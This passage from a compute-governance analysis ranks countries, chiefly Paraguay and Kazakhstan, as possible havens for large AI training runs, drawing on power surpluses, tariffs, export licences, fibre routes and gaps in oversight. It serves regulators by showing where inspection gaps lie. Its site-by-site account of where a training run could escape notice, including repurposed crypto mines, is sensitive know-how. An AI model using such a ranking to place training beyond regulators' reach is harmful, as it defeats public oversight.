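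Defenders of licensing can reply that the new rule relies less on government agents because it makes the supplier responsible for finding out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre doesn't answer, that counts against the supplier. Nvidia and the server makers have far more staff than the bureau, and know their customers better. The owner of a data centre also needs new chips every few years, so being put on the Entity List would eventually ruin the business. Congress may also reward people who report chip smuggling. Senator Warner's office (2026) announced in May that the Senate had passed a bill to do so, though the House still had to vote on it.

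This reply is fairly convincing for large cloud companies that expect to be in business in ten years, but weaker for an owner set up to serve one client. A training run takes months, and the Megaspeed case took more than a year, so the run could end before any penalty arrived. Suppliers also gain from the sales they are supposed to police. The ranking should therefore treat licence conditions as effective oversight only where there is some evidence of inspections, audits or refusals, and otherwise only as a limit on chip supply.

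The Gulf shows what stronger conditions might look like. In late 2024, Transformer reported that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to cut ties with Chinese suppliers while its partner Microsoft waited for American licences. The Commerce Department had just created a programme that let approved foreign data centres receive chips more easily if they met security standards in advance. Tim Fist, a co-author of the proposal by Heim and colleagues, thought such bargains could grow into a "chips-for-peace-style" arrangement among many countries. The November rule abolished the programme, so each large project now depends more on its own negotiations.

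### Data embassies

A host country can also agree to let another country's law apply inside a data centre, an arrangement called a data embassy. The best-known belongs to Estonia, which keeps copies of important state records in Luxembourg in case of an attack at home. A treaty between the two countries bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the premises without Estonia's permission.

Saudi Arabia wants to apply the idea to commercial computing. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment in April 2025, with different arrangements for different users:

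- In a "private hub", a foreign government has a data centre for its own use, under its own law.
- In an "extended hub", a company runs the site under an agreement with a foreign government, whose law applies there.
- In a "virtual hub", an ordinary provider in Saudi Arabia stores customers' content under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi authorities have approved.

The main purpose is to reassure foreign customers that Saudi officials will not read their data. The effect on oversight of training depends on which foreign law applies and whether it covers training. Suppose a French company ran an extended hub near Riyadh under EU law. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would still apply only if somebody placed the model on the EU market, so the change of law would add no such duties for a model sold only in Asia.

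The agreement could even make oversight worse. If it kept Saudi inspectors out and France sent none of its own, no inspector could enter the building. An overseer should therefore find out which government has the right to inspect each hub, and whether that government has officials in the country to do so. Saudi Arabia would still control the power supply, and could presumably end the agreement for a serious enough reason.

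### Measures of weak regulation

Most of the data available for scoring countries on regulation does not measure whether a government has power over a training run. Law trackers, such as the OECD's database of national AI policies, record what governments have published, and many of the entries are strategies to attract investment or train engineers. A country with fifteen such documents may have no power over a training run. Even a binding AI statute may cover only matters such as faked videos and hiring software.

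Readiness indices are a worse measure of oversight. Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index* scores how well prepared governments are to benefit from AI, especially in public services. The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index* combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and the legal framework. Good infrastructure raises a country's score on both and also makes the country a better place for a large training run. If the ranking treated a low score as a sign of weak oversight, it would favour poor countries that cannot host such a run. The UAE and Singapore score well on such indices, but neither has a general law on training large models.

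Governments without an AI statute can still have a lot of control. Kazakhstan restricted its cryptocurrency miners without needing a law on computing. A state-owned utility that supplies 100 MW to a site knows where the site is and how much power it uses, and can require information about the tenants as a condition of the sale. Malaysia seems to be moving in this direction. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

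A government that has the power to supervise a tenant may not want to use it. The utility that supplies the data centre may depend on it for a large part of its income, and the utility's managers may prefer not to know what the tenant is doing. A country can also leave its AI statute unenforced, as many EU members showed when they missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities responsible for much of the AI Act.

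For the ranking, the regulation score should rest on evidence of what officials can do and have done at a particular kind of site. Three yes-or-no questions cover most of it for a data centre of 25 MW or more:

1. Does a public body have to approve the site or its power supply?
2. Can that body, or another one, demand to know who the tenants are and how much computing they use?
3. Has it ever inspected, restricted or disconnected a large computing site?

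Each "no" raises the country's score for weak oversight. The oversight gate removes countries that already inspect large training runs and can stop them, which currently excludes few countries, if any. SB 53 and the AI Act's rules on sales do not belong in a host country's score, because they apply to the developer and the model regardless of which country the developer chooses.

The chip gate can be stricter. A country passes if its location does not trigger a licence requirement for chips, or if it does and there is good evidence that chips have arrived. Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia need that evidence because their locations trigger the requirement. Paraguay, Iceland, Norway and Ethiopia pass without it, although any of them could still fail for lack of a working data centre with chips in it.

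## Paraguay: hydropower from Itaipu

Paraguay owns half of Itaipu, a hydroelectric dam of about 14 GW on the Paraná River, on Paraguay's border with Brazil. The Brazilian newspaper Tribuna do Paraná reports that the dam supplies about 90% of Paraguay's electricity and 7% of Brazil's.

Brazil and Paraguay set the terms for Itaipu in a 1973 treaty. Each country owns half of the dam's output and has the right to buy whatever the other does not use at home, according to *O megaprojeto de IA no Paraguai que vai retirar energia do Brasil* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. Paraguay has always had a surplus, which Brazil has bought.

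Electricity used by a data centre in Paraguay counts as domestic consumption, even if all the centre's customers are abroad. Brazil therefore has no claim under the treaty to that electricity, and no say in who uses it. Selling computing lets Paraguay earn money abroad from electricity that it can't sell directly to third countries.

### The revision of Annex C

Annex C of the treaty governs the dam's finances, including what Brazil pays for Paraguay's surplus. Brazil and Paraguay have been negotiating its revision since 2023, when the dam's owners finished paying off the construction debt. In May 2024 they agreed on a tariff of $19.28 a month per kilowatt for 2024 to 2026. They also agreed in outline that from 2027 the tariff would cover only operating costs, and that Paraguay could sell its surplus freely on the Brazilian market.

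Paraguay and Brazil have still not agreed on the final text of the annex. The original deadline was December 2024, and Paraguay's foreign minister now expects to deal with the annex during 2027, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color (*Alliana viajará a Brasil para definir con Lula la tarifa de Itaipú*, 2026). The tariff is more urgent because the current one expires on 31 December. The dam's Brazilian director wants $10 to $12. In September his Paraguayan counterpart wanted a higher figure, because Paraguay funds public programmes from Itaipu's income.

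Paraguay's Senate removed President Santiago Peña in November over the failure of Ueno Bank, which left about $183 million of Itaipu's money frozen, according to *Paraguay y Brasil negocian el futuro de la energía* (Informe Corrientes, 2026). His successor, Pedro Alliana, met Brazil's President Lula on 4 December. They agreed that negotiators would meet in Brasília on 16 December to discuss the tariff and the annex, according to *Paraguay y Brasil acuerdan retomar este mes las negociaciones sobre Itaipú* (Ríos and Garay Caballero, 2026).

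The outcome will determine how much Paraguay could earn by selling the electricity to Brazil instead, and therefore how good a deal the data centre is for Paraguay. It will not affect whether the data centre can get the electricity.

### How fast the surplus is shrinking

The figures below come from Veja and from the Acende Brasil institute, a Brazilian research group that Tribuna do Paraná cites.

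| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Paraguay took from Itaipu | 19,500 GWh | 25,800 GWh |
| Paraguay's share of the dam's output | 23% | 36% |
| Surplus ceded to Brazil | 22,203 GWh | 10,455 GWh |

The surplus fell by 53% in two years. Veja links the fall to Paraguay's growing consumption, but that seems to explain only about half of it. The shares in the table imply that the dam produced about 85,000 GWh in 2023 and 72,000 GWh in 2025, so each country's half shrank by roughly 6,500 GWh. If low water caused the drop in output, a wet year would restore some of the surplus.

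A projection in Tribuna do Paraná that Paraguay will use its full half of Itaipu's power by 2030 looks about right. Paraguay's use of that power has grown by about 3,150 GWh a year. At that rate, it would use up the 2025 surplus by early 2029, or somewhat later if the dam's output recovers. Growth may also be speeding up. Two campaign groups quoted in ABC Color's *Denuncian que ANDE fijó a Araico/Crusoe una tarifa fija por 15 años* (2026) say electricity demand rose 14.4% a year from 2022 to 2025 and 17.9% in the first eight months of this year.

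The largest data-centre project with a power contract needs about 280 MW. If it runs constantly, it uses:

280 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 2.45 million MWh, or 2.45 TWh

The project would use 23% of the 2025 surplus, but Paraguay's own demand has recently grown by that amount about every nine months, so the surplus would run out soon even without the project. A 25 MW site, the minimum size for this ranking, would use about 2% of the surplus.

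The 2025 surplus averages nearly 1,200 MW over the year. The state utility, ANDE, can offer much less, because a data centre also needs power on hot evenings, when other demand is high. Miguel Báez, who headed ANDE until November, put the available power at about 750 MW, of which 464 MW remained after the 280 MW project signed its contract. ABC Color's *Piden 6.000 MW y quedan 464* (2026) reports that other developers have asked for around 6,000 MW, more than the whole country's peak demand. Báez said some of them were not very serious.

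### What runs today

Most of the computing in Paraguay is cryptocurrency mining. The mines have about 1,300 MW of connected power, and ANDE has contracts with 32 of them. HIVE Digital Technologies, one of the best-known miners, has a campus in Yguazú, in eastern Paraguay. It planned to add 100 MW there by the third quarter of this year and describes its sites as a possible first step towards more advanced data centres.

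HIVE has also brought a small part of its AI business to Paraguay. New Energy Events' *Hive Digital Technologies to launch Buzz Cloud AI platform in Paraguay* describes a planned cluster of AI chips in a data centre in the capital, Asunción, for universities, banks and hospitals. *Crusoe построит 106-МВт ЦОД в Парагвае совместно с Araico*, from the Russian trade site ServerNews, lists the service as running, along with data centres of the companies Tigo, IPXON and Penguin. Neither source gives the size of the cluster, but given these customers and the shared building, it is probably far below 25 MW.

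### The Araico and Crusoe site

The most advanced AI project belongs to Araico, an energy and data-centre developer, and Crusoe, an American cloud company building a campus in Texas for OpenAI. The US State Department announced their partnership on 21 October, with a first phase due in mid-2027. The next day ANDE signed a 15-year power contract with Kuntur, a Paraguayan company linked to Araico. The contract gives Kuntur 6 MW from 1 December 2026, 146 MW from April 2028 and 286 MW from April 2029, according to ABC Color's *¿Es beneficioso para la ANDE?* (2026).

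The phase due in mid-2027 can therefore only be very small, unless Crusoe brings its own generators. ServerNews gives the planned IT capacity as 106 MW, rising later to about 208 MW. These figures fit the contract's second and third stages well, because the grid power for each is 1.38 times the IT capacity. The widely reported 106 MW should therefore be available in April 2028 at the earliest.

Some work has begun. The industry minister said on a November visit that the site had been a soya field a few months earlier, according to ABC Color's *Data Center de Araico en Yguazú* (2026). A search in early December found no report that the first 6 MW had started on time.

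Araico's full plan, Iguazú AI City, is a $12 billion, 1.3 GW campus. At constant full load it would need more than 11 TWh a year, more than the entire surplus of 2025. Araico wants private power stations to supply the later stages, and Báez said ANDE would not provide more than 286 MW.

### The other announcements

In May, Peña and Taiwan's President William Lai announced a joint AI hub with 50/50 ownership. It was one of seven agreements from a state visit, according to The Rio Times' *Paraguay and Taiwan Strike 50/50 Deal on AI Megahub* (2026). ABC Color puts the final phase at 1,000 MW, more than twice the power ANDE has left. Luis Benítez Aguilar, of the Paraguayan Society for Artificial Intelligence, told the newspaper that Taiwan could not simply supply the chips, because it makes them for Nvidia and does not own them.

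X8 Cloud, a Los Angeles company, has spoken of investing between $10 billion and $50 billion over 30 years. LM Neuquén's *Cómo es el megacentro de datos de IA* reported that the company was still seeking a power contract, ideally for 30 or 50 years. Its memorandum with ANDE is for 250 MW.

| Project | Stage in December 2026 | Power | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mines, including HIVE's | operational | about 1,300 MW | contracts end in December 2027 |
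| HIVE's AI cloud in Asunción | reported operational | not published | |
| Araico and Crusoe, first stage | under construction | 6 MW | mid-2027 |
| Araico and Crusoe, later stages | announced, with a power contract | 146 MW, then 286 MW | April 2028 and April 2029 |
| Rest of Araico's campus | announced | up to 1,300 MW in total | none |
| Taiwanese hub | announced | up to 1,000 MW | none |
| X8 Cloud | announced | 250 MW | none |

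### What ANDE charges

ANDE created a separate tariff for AI data centres in October. Customers pay for the energy they use and for reserved power, the maximum they may draw at any one time. ABC Color's *Tarifa para centros de IA* (2026) gives the rates at 220 kilovolts, the level for the largest sites. Energy costs $41.10 per megawatt-hour from 6 to 10 p.m. on Mondays to Saturdays and $34.26 at other times. Reserved power costs $5.81 per kilowatt per month for the peak hours and $3.87 for the rest.

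A site that uses all its reserved power around the clock has 24 peak hours and 144 other hours a week, and about 730 hours a month, so it pays on average:

(24 × $41.10 + 144 × $34.26) / 168 + ($5.81 + $3.87) × 1,000 / 730 ≈ $48.50 per MWh

This is very close to the $48.91 per megawatt-hour (4.9 cents per kilowatt-hour) that Báez gave for the Kuntur contract. A site that used only half its reserved power would pay about $62 per megawatt-hour, because the fixed charge would be spread over fewer megawatt-hours.

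Miners pay about $44 per MWh and ordinary industry pays $35, according to ABC Color's *Araico pagaría a la ANDE US$ 45 MWh* (2026). The new tariff for AI data centres rises with American inflation from July 2028, by at least 2.5% a year. ANDE reviews the tariff every two years against its own generating costs, but does not lower it if those costs fall, according to ABC Color's *Tarifa de la ANDE para centros de IA subirá como mínimo 2,5%* (2026).

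Compared with 8-cent power, Paraguay's tariff is worth only about four months of delay to the owner in the Carnegie model.

The shorter wait for power may be a greater attraction. If Kuntur gets its 146 MW on schedule, it will have waited about 17 months from signing the contract, compared with 22 months from approval to operation in the UAE. The site is next to a large substation, so it does not need a long new line. Sites closer to Asunción may have to wait for a 500-kilovolt line from Yguazú. ABC Color's *ANDE energiza nuevo transformador en La Victoria y reporta avances en Yguazú* (2026) reports that this line is 80% complete, with no completion date.

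### The argument over prices and jobs

Paraguayans have argued all year about cheap power for data centres. Peña's government tried to set preferential prices by decree in February, but the decrees met strong opposition and no longer apply. ANDE then set the tariff itself.

The main objection is that households will end up paying. The campaign groups Itaipú Causa Nacional and Itaipú es también soberanía calculate that ANDE should charge at least $63.40 per megawatt-hour to cover its transmission and other costs. Once the hydropower surplus has gone, ANDE will need more expensive sources, which the groups estimate will cost $100 or more per megawatt-hour. They estimate a subsidy of more than $3.5 billion over the 15-year contract.

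That total seems too high. It matches a shortfall of $94.30 on every megawatt-hour for 15 years at 286 MW, but Kuntur gets that much power only from 2029, and the surplus may last until about 2030. The argument is still right in direction, because a long contract at a nearly fixed price leaves somebody other than the buyer to pay if generating costs jump. The review every two years protects ANDE only partly. A change of more than 30% triggers a full review, but its outcome is uncertain.

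Báez replied that the power is spare and would otherwise go to Brazil for $12 per megawatt-hour. He said that at full use Kuntur would bring ANDE about $10 million a month and pay for its own connection, so other customers would lose nothing. ABC Color's *ANDE recibiría unos US$ 10 millones mensuales* (2026) reports these claims, and the monthly income is consistent with the tariff.

The $12 is misleading, however, because Brazil pays about $50 in total. Of that, $37.40 covers the cost of the dam's energy and $12.60 is compensation to Paraguay, according to an opinion piece, ABC Color's *¿Defenderá Alliana a la patria en Itaipú?* (2026). ANDE also has to pay the dam for the energy it sells to Kuntur. If that energy also costs $37.40, ANDE keeps about $11.50 of the $48.91 Kuntur pays, before delivery costs. Paraguay would then earn slightly less from selling to the data centre than from selling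 to Brazil.

This could change next month. A dam tariff of $10 to $12 would cut the energy cost to between $19 and $23, so ANDE would keep $26 to $30. But if Paraguay also wins the right to sell its surplus at Brazilian market prices, it could earn more from exports. ANDE signed a 15-year contract before either the tariff or the export terms were settled.

Adolfo Villalba, general secretary of the workers' union at ANDE, said in ABC Color's *Acuerdo entre empresa estadounidense y la Itaipú* (2026) that the price covers ANDE's costs and complies with the law, but that ANDE might have got a better price with so many companies interested. *ANDE-Araico* (Bogarín, 2026) reports that a former technical manager of the utility does not know whether other companies had a chance to compete, because ANDE has not published the contract.

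The objection about jobs is harder to answer. HIVE has reported 0.83 jobs per megawatt, which would mean about 240 jobs at 286 MW. The campaign groups compare this with 741 per megawatt across the whole economy. Benítez Aguilar expects no more than 20 permanent jobs at the Taiwanese hub. Araico says it will train Paraguayan engineers and hire local workers, but most of the work a data centre creates comes during construction.

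These arguments matter to an overseer because they make the government's support less certain. Peña, who promoted the projects, is now in prison, and a successor facing rising electricity bills could well ask more questions about what the data centres do.

### Fibre routes and the law

Paraguay's data traffic leaves through Brazil or Argentina, so the country probably has at least two separate routes. The route score should stay provisional until someone has checked how much capacity a customer can lease on each route and whether the routes share a crossing. A site at Yguazú is close to the Brazilian border, and ANDE asks applicants for redundant fibre, so a large new site should easily have the 10 Gbit/s that the ranking requires.

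The status of any AI bill in Paraguay's Congress also still needs checking, and the ranking should leave that entry blank rather than assume there is no bill. A bill would bind nobody until it passed, so what ANDE can already do matters more.

ANDE, a public utility, must approve the power supply for each large site. Its October resolution requires applicants to disclose the makers and models of their hardware, its total computing capacity and who owns the company, and to have a firm contract with a "world-class" customer. ANDE can also ask two ministries for further reports. These requirements are close to the customer checks that Heim and colleagues proposed, although ANDE mainly wants to screen out applicants who aren't serious.

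But the applicant provides this information before it gets a connection. The published requirements don't oblige it to report later what its tenants are training, and a cloud company's tenants can change every month. ANDE signed the Kuntur contract one day after it issued the resolution, and it's unclear whether Kuntur had submitted the documents. Báez himself was unsure who owned Kuntur. In an interview he first said that Kuntur belonged to Araico, and then that Kuntur was one of Araico's shareholders.

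The end of the miners' contracts in December 2027 will make it easier to judge how firmly ANDE acts. An Araico director expects ANDE to stop supplying the miners then, which would show that it can remove 1,300 MW of computing from the grid.

### Paraguay's result

| Condition | Position in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus power | about 464 MW uncommitted, perhaps none by 2030 | passes for now |
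| Operational AI site of 25 MW | none known, 146 MW from the grid due in April 2028 | fails |
| Access to chips | no general need for an American export licence | passes |
| Connection of 10 Gbit/s | likely at any large new site | provisional pass |
| Weak oversight | checks on applicants, no known checks on training | stays in the ranking |
| Electricity price | 4.9 cents per kilowatt-hour | middling |
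| Time to power | about 17 months from contract, if on schedule | good |

Paraguay does not qualify today because it lacks a large enough AI data centre. It could qualify in April 2028, when Kuntur is due to receive more power. ANDE may have no power left for a developer who arrives after that, since the surplus could be gone within two years.

### An American data centre in Paraguay

Even a finished Crusoe site might be a weak haven, because an American company would run it. The US government could ask that company about its customers or threaten its supply of chips. ServerNews also names the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender, among the project's partners and investors, and lenders usually monitor how their money is used.

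No US federal law requires Crusoe to report a large training run, whether in Paraguay or in Texas, so the American and Paraguayan governments might not learn of one. American officials would know which company to contact, but they would need a reason to do so.

I think the site is a weak candidate, and it would hardly be one at all if Congress required American cloud companies to report large training runs at their foreign sites.

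The mines could be harder to oversee. Together they have 1,300 MW of grid connections, some belong to companies little known outside the industry, and one 25 MW mine with new cooling and the right chips would be enough for a regulated training run. Their owners would need new power contracts from 2028. ANDE could then demand the same details about hardware and customers that it now asks of AI data centres, and do so again every year.

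## Central Asia: coal power in Kazakhstan, shortages in the hydropower states

Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, like Paraguay, get most of their electricity from big dams, but Kyrgyzstan has no power to spare. In 2025 it used 19.3 TWh (billion kilowatt-hours) and generated 15.4 TWh, according to 24.kg's *Annual electricity deficit in Kyrgyzstan reaches 3.9 billion kWh*, and it imported nearly all of the difference. A 25 MW data centre running constantly would use about 0.22 TWh a year, as much as all of the country's small hydropower plants produced.

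### Why dams run short in winter

The region's rivers carry melted snow and ice, so they are fullest in summer. In winter the flow drops just as people switch on electric heaters. A reservoir can save some summer water for winter, but farmers downstream in Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan want it in summer for their fields.

The Kambar-Ata-2 hydropower plant can deliver 120 MW from April to September, but only about 90 MW in the other months. 24.kg's *30 MW to miners while households face power shortages* reports that for about 15 years, old lines and transformers kept the last 30 MW from reaching the grid even in summer. The government invited an investor to build a cryptocurrency mine at the plant to use that power. New equipment now lets all of it reach consumers in summer, so it is no longer spare.

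The crypto mine is one of two in Kyrgyzstan, according to President Sadyr Japarov. It has enough power for a 25 MW AI site but would need new cooling and chips. The state grid company will take it over in two or three years. The other mine, in Kemin, runs on electricity from Russia and Kazakhstan, and the government may suspend it in winter. Kyrgyzstan issues no new mining permits because of the power shortage.

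During the morning and evening peaks, Kyrgyz smart meters limit each household to 3 kilowatts instead of the usual 5, which a kettle and a small heater can use up. 24.kg's *Electricity consumption restrictions in Kyrgyzstan to be lifted in 2029* reports that the energy minister expects to lift the limit in 2028–2029 if builders finish the Kara-Keche thermal power station by the end of 2028. The Kambarata-1 dam, a much larger project that Japarov says would make the country an electricity exporter, will come later. Until then, Kyrgyzstan depends on imports from neighbours that are often short of power themselves in winter.

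Tajikistan has a similar problem. It gets nearly all its electricity from dams and has rationed power to rural households in many winters. It hopes to fix this mainly with Rogun, a dam planned for about 3,600 MW. The first two turbines started in 2018 and 2019, but they produce much less than they eventually could because the dam is still far below its final height. The full project is unlikely to be ready before the 2030s, so the current winter's rationing limits are worth checking before scoring Tajikistan.

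The Eurasian Development Bank expects electricity use in Central Asia to rise by 27% by 2030, according to 24.kg's *Central Asia to face growing electricity shortages, EDB names main risks*. The bank warns that new power stations will not be enough without better power lines, storage and reserve plants.

### Kazakhstan's power balance

Kazakhstan burns coal for most of its electricity, so a dry year matters less there. Its shortage is also much smaller. The figures below come from BAQ.KZ's *Цена искусственного интеллекта*, which cites the grid operator KEGOC for 2025 and the energy ministry for the forecasts.

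| Year | Generation | Consumption | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 123.1 TWh | 124.6 TWh | −1.5 TWh |
| 2026, forecast | 126.5 TWh | 127.9 TWh | −1.4 TWh |
| 2027, forecast | 134.1 TWh | 132.8 TWh | +1.3 TWh |
| 2030, forecast | 173.8 TWh | 150.7 TWh | +23.1 TWh |

President Tokayev has given a higher figure for imports in 2025, 3.7 TWh, according to Zakon.kz's *Электр қуаты жеткіліксіз болса, еліміз ойдағыдай дами алмайды*. The two figures are probably consistent. In October he complained that Kazakhstan buys electricity from its neighbours at high prices in winter and returns it at very low prices in summer, so 3.7 TWh may be the total it bought and 1.5 TWh its net imports after the returns.

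The forecast surplus for 2027 averages only about 150 MW. The first phase of the country's main AI project, at 215 MW, would use 1.9 TWh a year at constant full load. That is more than the surplus, unless the forecast already includes the project. To reach the forecast surplus, generation would have to rise by 6% in one year, but it rose by 2% in the first nine months of 2026.

The government says it will end the deficit by the end of March 2027 and have a lasting surplus by 2029. It is counting on 81 power projects totalling 15.3 GW, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov Holds a Meeting on the Generation of New Capacities*. Tokayev has been less confident. He said in the October speech that new plants in four places, including Ekibastuz, were behind schedule and that current output was "catastrophically" short of what the planned data centres and other industry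 need, as reported in Kazpravda.kz's *Глава государства озвучил проблемы в энергетической сфере*.

Annual totals also don't show the hours when demand is hardest to meet. KEGOC expects demand to peak at 18,200 MW this winter, 480 MW more than last winter. That increase is more than twice the power of the AI project's first phase.

### Data Center Valley

The project, Data Center Valley, is in Ekibastuz, a coal-mining town in the north. Kazakhtelecom, the state-run telecoms company, is developing it next to GRES-1, a 4,040 MW coal power station that already supplies other customers. According to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan builds $5 billion AI data center hub in Ekibastuz*, clients have reserved all 215 MW of the first phase, the first 50 MW data centre should open in the second quarter of 2027, and the site could eventually reach 1 GW.

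Electricity will cost from 2.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Kazakhtelecom's chairman, Bagdat Mussin, attributes the price to opencast coal from Ekibastuz. El País' *Kazajistán, la república exsoviética* (2026) attributes it to the country's uranium, but Kazakhstan has no working nuclear power station. Compared with Paraguay's 4.9 cents, the tariff would save the owner in the Carnegie model about $140 million over the life of a 100 MW site, roughly what a three-month delay would cost.

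Officials published different plans for the valley during the year. The AI ministry expected about $30 billion of investment, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan in Talks With Global Tech Giants for Data Center Valley*. The figure was $10 billion when the government signed agreements with Nvidia and Firebird, an American AI data-centre builder, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Data Center Valley*. Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, reported the prime minister's account to the president a month later. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to commission first facility of Data Center Valley by June 2027* gives the construction timetable, and Profit.kz's *Жаслан Мадиев ознакомился с ходом строительства Data Center Valley в Экибастузе* gives two different investment totals. The last row comes from Nvidia, as reported in ServerNews' *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA*.

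| 2026 | Source | Power | Investment | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Astana Times | 300 MW, later 1 GW | about $30 billion | not given |
| June | Government of Kazakhstan | 300 MW available, later 1 GW | $10 billion | 2027 |
| July | Trend | 250 MW, of which 125 MW first | over $10 billion, of which $5 billion first | 2027 |
| August | Qazinform | 50 MW first, with a 215 MW substation | not given | June 2027 |
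| October | Qazinform | 215 MW first phase, later 1 GW | about $5 billion | second quarter of 2027 |
| October | Profit.kz | 215 MW first phase, 300 MW during 2027 | $10 billion and $5 billion | not given |
| Autumn | ServerNews | about 500 MW for Firebird after its second phase | not given | third quarter of 2027 |

Most of these figures describe different parts of the same project. Firebird (2026) says that it has secured 125 MW in the valley and an American export authorisation. UA.News' *Firebird.ai receives license for 45,000 Nvidia GPUs for Kazakhstan* puts the licence at 45,000 Grace Blackwell chips, while the June agreements mention 100,000 chips. Firebird's first data centre, in Armenia, provides a way to compare the numbers. It has 6,144 Nvidia chips and 15 MW, according to The Next Web, or about 2.4 kW per chip. At that rate:

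45,000 × 2.4 kW ≈ 110 MW

100,000 × 2.4 kW ≈ 240 MW

The licensed chips roughly fill Firebird's 125 MW, and 100,000 chips would fill the 250 MW in the prime minister's account. Trend's figure of about 100,000 chips for the first 125 MW looks like a mistake. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, 125 MW costs $5.5 billion and 250 MW costs $11 billion. The 215 MW in the October figures matches the substation's capacity.

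The start dates may also differ because they measure different events. Kazakhtelecom plans to finish the first building in June 2027, and Nvidia expects commercial service in the third quarter. Time to power should run to the later date, about 20 months after the project's launch in January 2026. Even that may be optimistic, because in August excavation was 90% complete and work on some of the foundations had only just begun. In Armenia, Firebird opened its 15 MW about nine months after it received an export licence, but it has not yet built anything close to 125 MW.

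If all 45,000 chips arrive, they could perform 10^26 operations in about four weeks at 40% of their top speed. The site would then easily pass the 25 MW threshold. It may also reach the separate 100 MW threshold, depending on whether Firebird's 125 MW includes cooling. If it does, the servers would get exactly 100 MW, because the valley's planned ratio of total power to server power is 1.25.

### What Kazakhstan has now

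Kazakhtelecom's existing data centres have 25 MW in total and 47% of the national market, according to Otyrar's *В Казахстане запустят суперкомпьютер в три раза мощнее текущего* (2026). That total matches the ranking's threshold, but the company spreads it over several ordinary data centres with more than 1,700 racks, few of which hold AI chips. ServerNews counts 400 Nvidia H200s and 480 B300s in Astana and Almaty, which together would need about five years to perform 10^26 operations.

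The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts just over 4,700 racks in Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan combined. At Kazakhtelecom's average of about 15 kW per rack, that would be about 70 MW, less than many single AI data centres.

Several other Kazakh projects are still mainly plans. China Energy Engineering Corporation (Energy China) planned to start a 100 MW data centre this year with 70% Chinese finance, according to Kazinform's *قىتايلىق كورپوراتسيا قازاقستاندا 100 مەگاۆاتت ەلەكتر تۇتىناتىن ورتالىق سالادى* (2025). A consortium led by JMOT04, a London company, has signed a memorandum for a data centre of up to $1.5 billion with its own 250 MW gas power station, which would reduce the load on the national grid. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Καζακστάν* (2026) notes that the government gave no completion date or funding details.

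### The critics and the government's answers

Marat Beksultanov, who runs the satellite-data company GeoBox, says the state is paying for most of Data Center Valley before anyone has committed to use it. His criticisms appear in a Radio Free Europe report carried by the Albanian news site Albeu. He also says that nobody outside the project knows who the final customers will be, and that the public cannot see the power contract, Firebird's lease or the documents on who pays for the cheap tariff. The government has promised that tariff for 20 years, while local businesses pay considerably more.

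The government says Kazakhtelecom will contribute only $1 billion of the $5 billion first phase. Firebird's local subsidiary is to finance the chips, while Kazakhtelecom provides power, cooling and network links, according to Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan, Firebird Ink $10 Billion AI Deal With Nvidia Support*. This split is plausible, since IT equipment makes up most of the cost. But Mussin has said that the valley needs several billion dollars, and that Kazakhtelecom is seeking money from bonds, the state development bank, and Chinese and American institutions. Profit.kz's *«Казахтелеком» хочет занять миллиарды долларов для «Долины ЦОД» с NVIDIA* reports that the amounts and dates are still unknown. The state's share could therefore grow well beyond $1 billion, especially if Firebird fails to raise its part.

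Mussin said in June that Firebird already had service agreements with "major global players", but he did not name them. Clubic's *Une mine de charbon géante va alimenter des data centers d'intelligence artificielle* lists Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 as interested, with no contract announced. Beksultanov and Mussin could both be partly right, because Firebird rents computing to others and can reserve a building without saying who will use it. Not knowing who the customers are matters more for oversight of training than the missing money does.

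Beksultanov also doubts that a coal-powered site can sell computing to Europe, where many companies have to report the emissions of the services they buy. The valley could therefore end up selling to customers elsewhere, including developers not covered by the AI Act's rules for models.

In Profit.kz's *Багдат Мусин*, Mussin puts the needs of Kazakhstan's current and planned data centres at 5 GW and says the country will avoid shortages by building power plants with more capacity than that. Those plants will also have to supply households and factories, and some are already late.

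Dinara Berdigulova, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, supports the project but wants its operators to pay for the grid upgrades they cause. In Qazinform's *Kazakhstan well positioned to become regional data center hub, says expert*, she proposes requiring sites above 50 to 100 MW to provide audited demand forecasts and proof of financing before connecting to the grid. Operators could be asked in the same application to name their tenants and state how much computing each will use.

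### Fibre routes and latency

Most of Kazakhstan's traffic to Europe crosses Russia, so its shortage of independent routes is a weakness. A planned cable under the Caspian Sea to Azerbaijan would avoid Russia, unlike a second Caspian cable that Kazakhstan is discussing with Russia. ServerNews' *АЭС — это долго* also mentions a 2025 agreement with Freedom Telecom for a fibre line across the country from west to east.

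The AI ministry claims a latency of 80 to 88 milliseconds for the valley, compared with 120 to 150 milliseconds on typical routes from Central Asia to Frankfurt or Hong Kong. It does not name the destination, so the claim is hard to check. The government plans to cut the latency to 57 milliseconds, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances 1 GW Data Center Valley Project in Ekibastuz* (2026). Frankfurt is about 4,500 km from Ekibastuz in a straight line, and light in fibre would need 45 milliseconds for the round trip. A latency of 57 milliseconds to Frankfurt is therefore possible, but only over a fairly direct cable.

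Mussin says international connections are even more important than cheap power. He is probably right for a business that answers requests from European customers. Training requires 10 Gbit/s, which the valley should easily have.

### The AI law and the two alliances

Kazakhstan has had a Law on Artificial Intelligence since January. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans practices such as covert manipulation and social scoring, and requires labels on AI-generated content. These rules concern how finished systems affect people. As far as is known, the law sets no computing threshold and doesn't require anyone to report a training run, though a Kazakh lawyer should confirm this before an overseer relies on it.

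The Astana International Financial Centre, a special zone in the capital, uses rules based on English common law and has its own court with British judges. These help foreign investors enforce contracts, but they do not give the court control over the power supply in Ekibastuz, 300 km away, or prevent the government from inspecting a data centre there.

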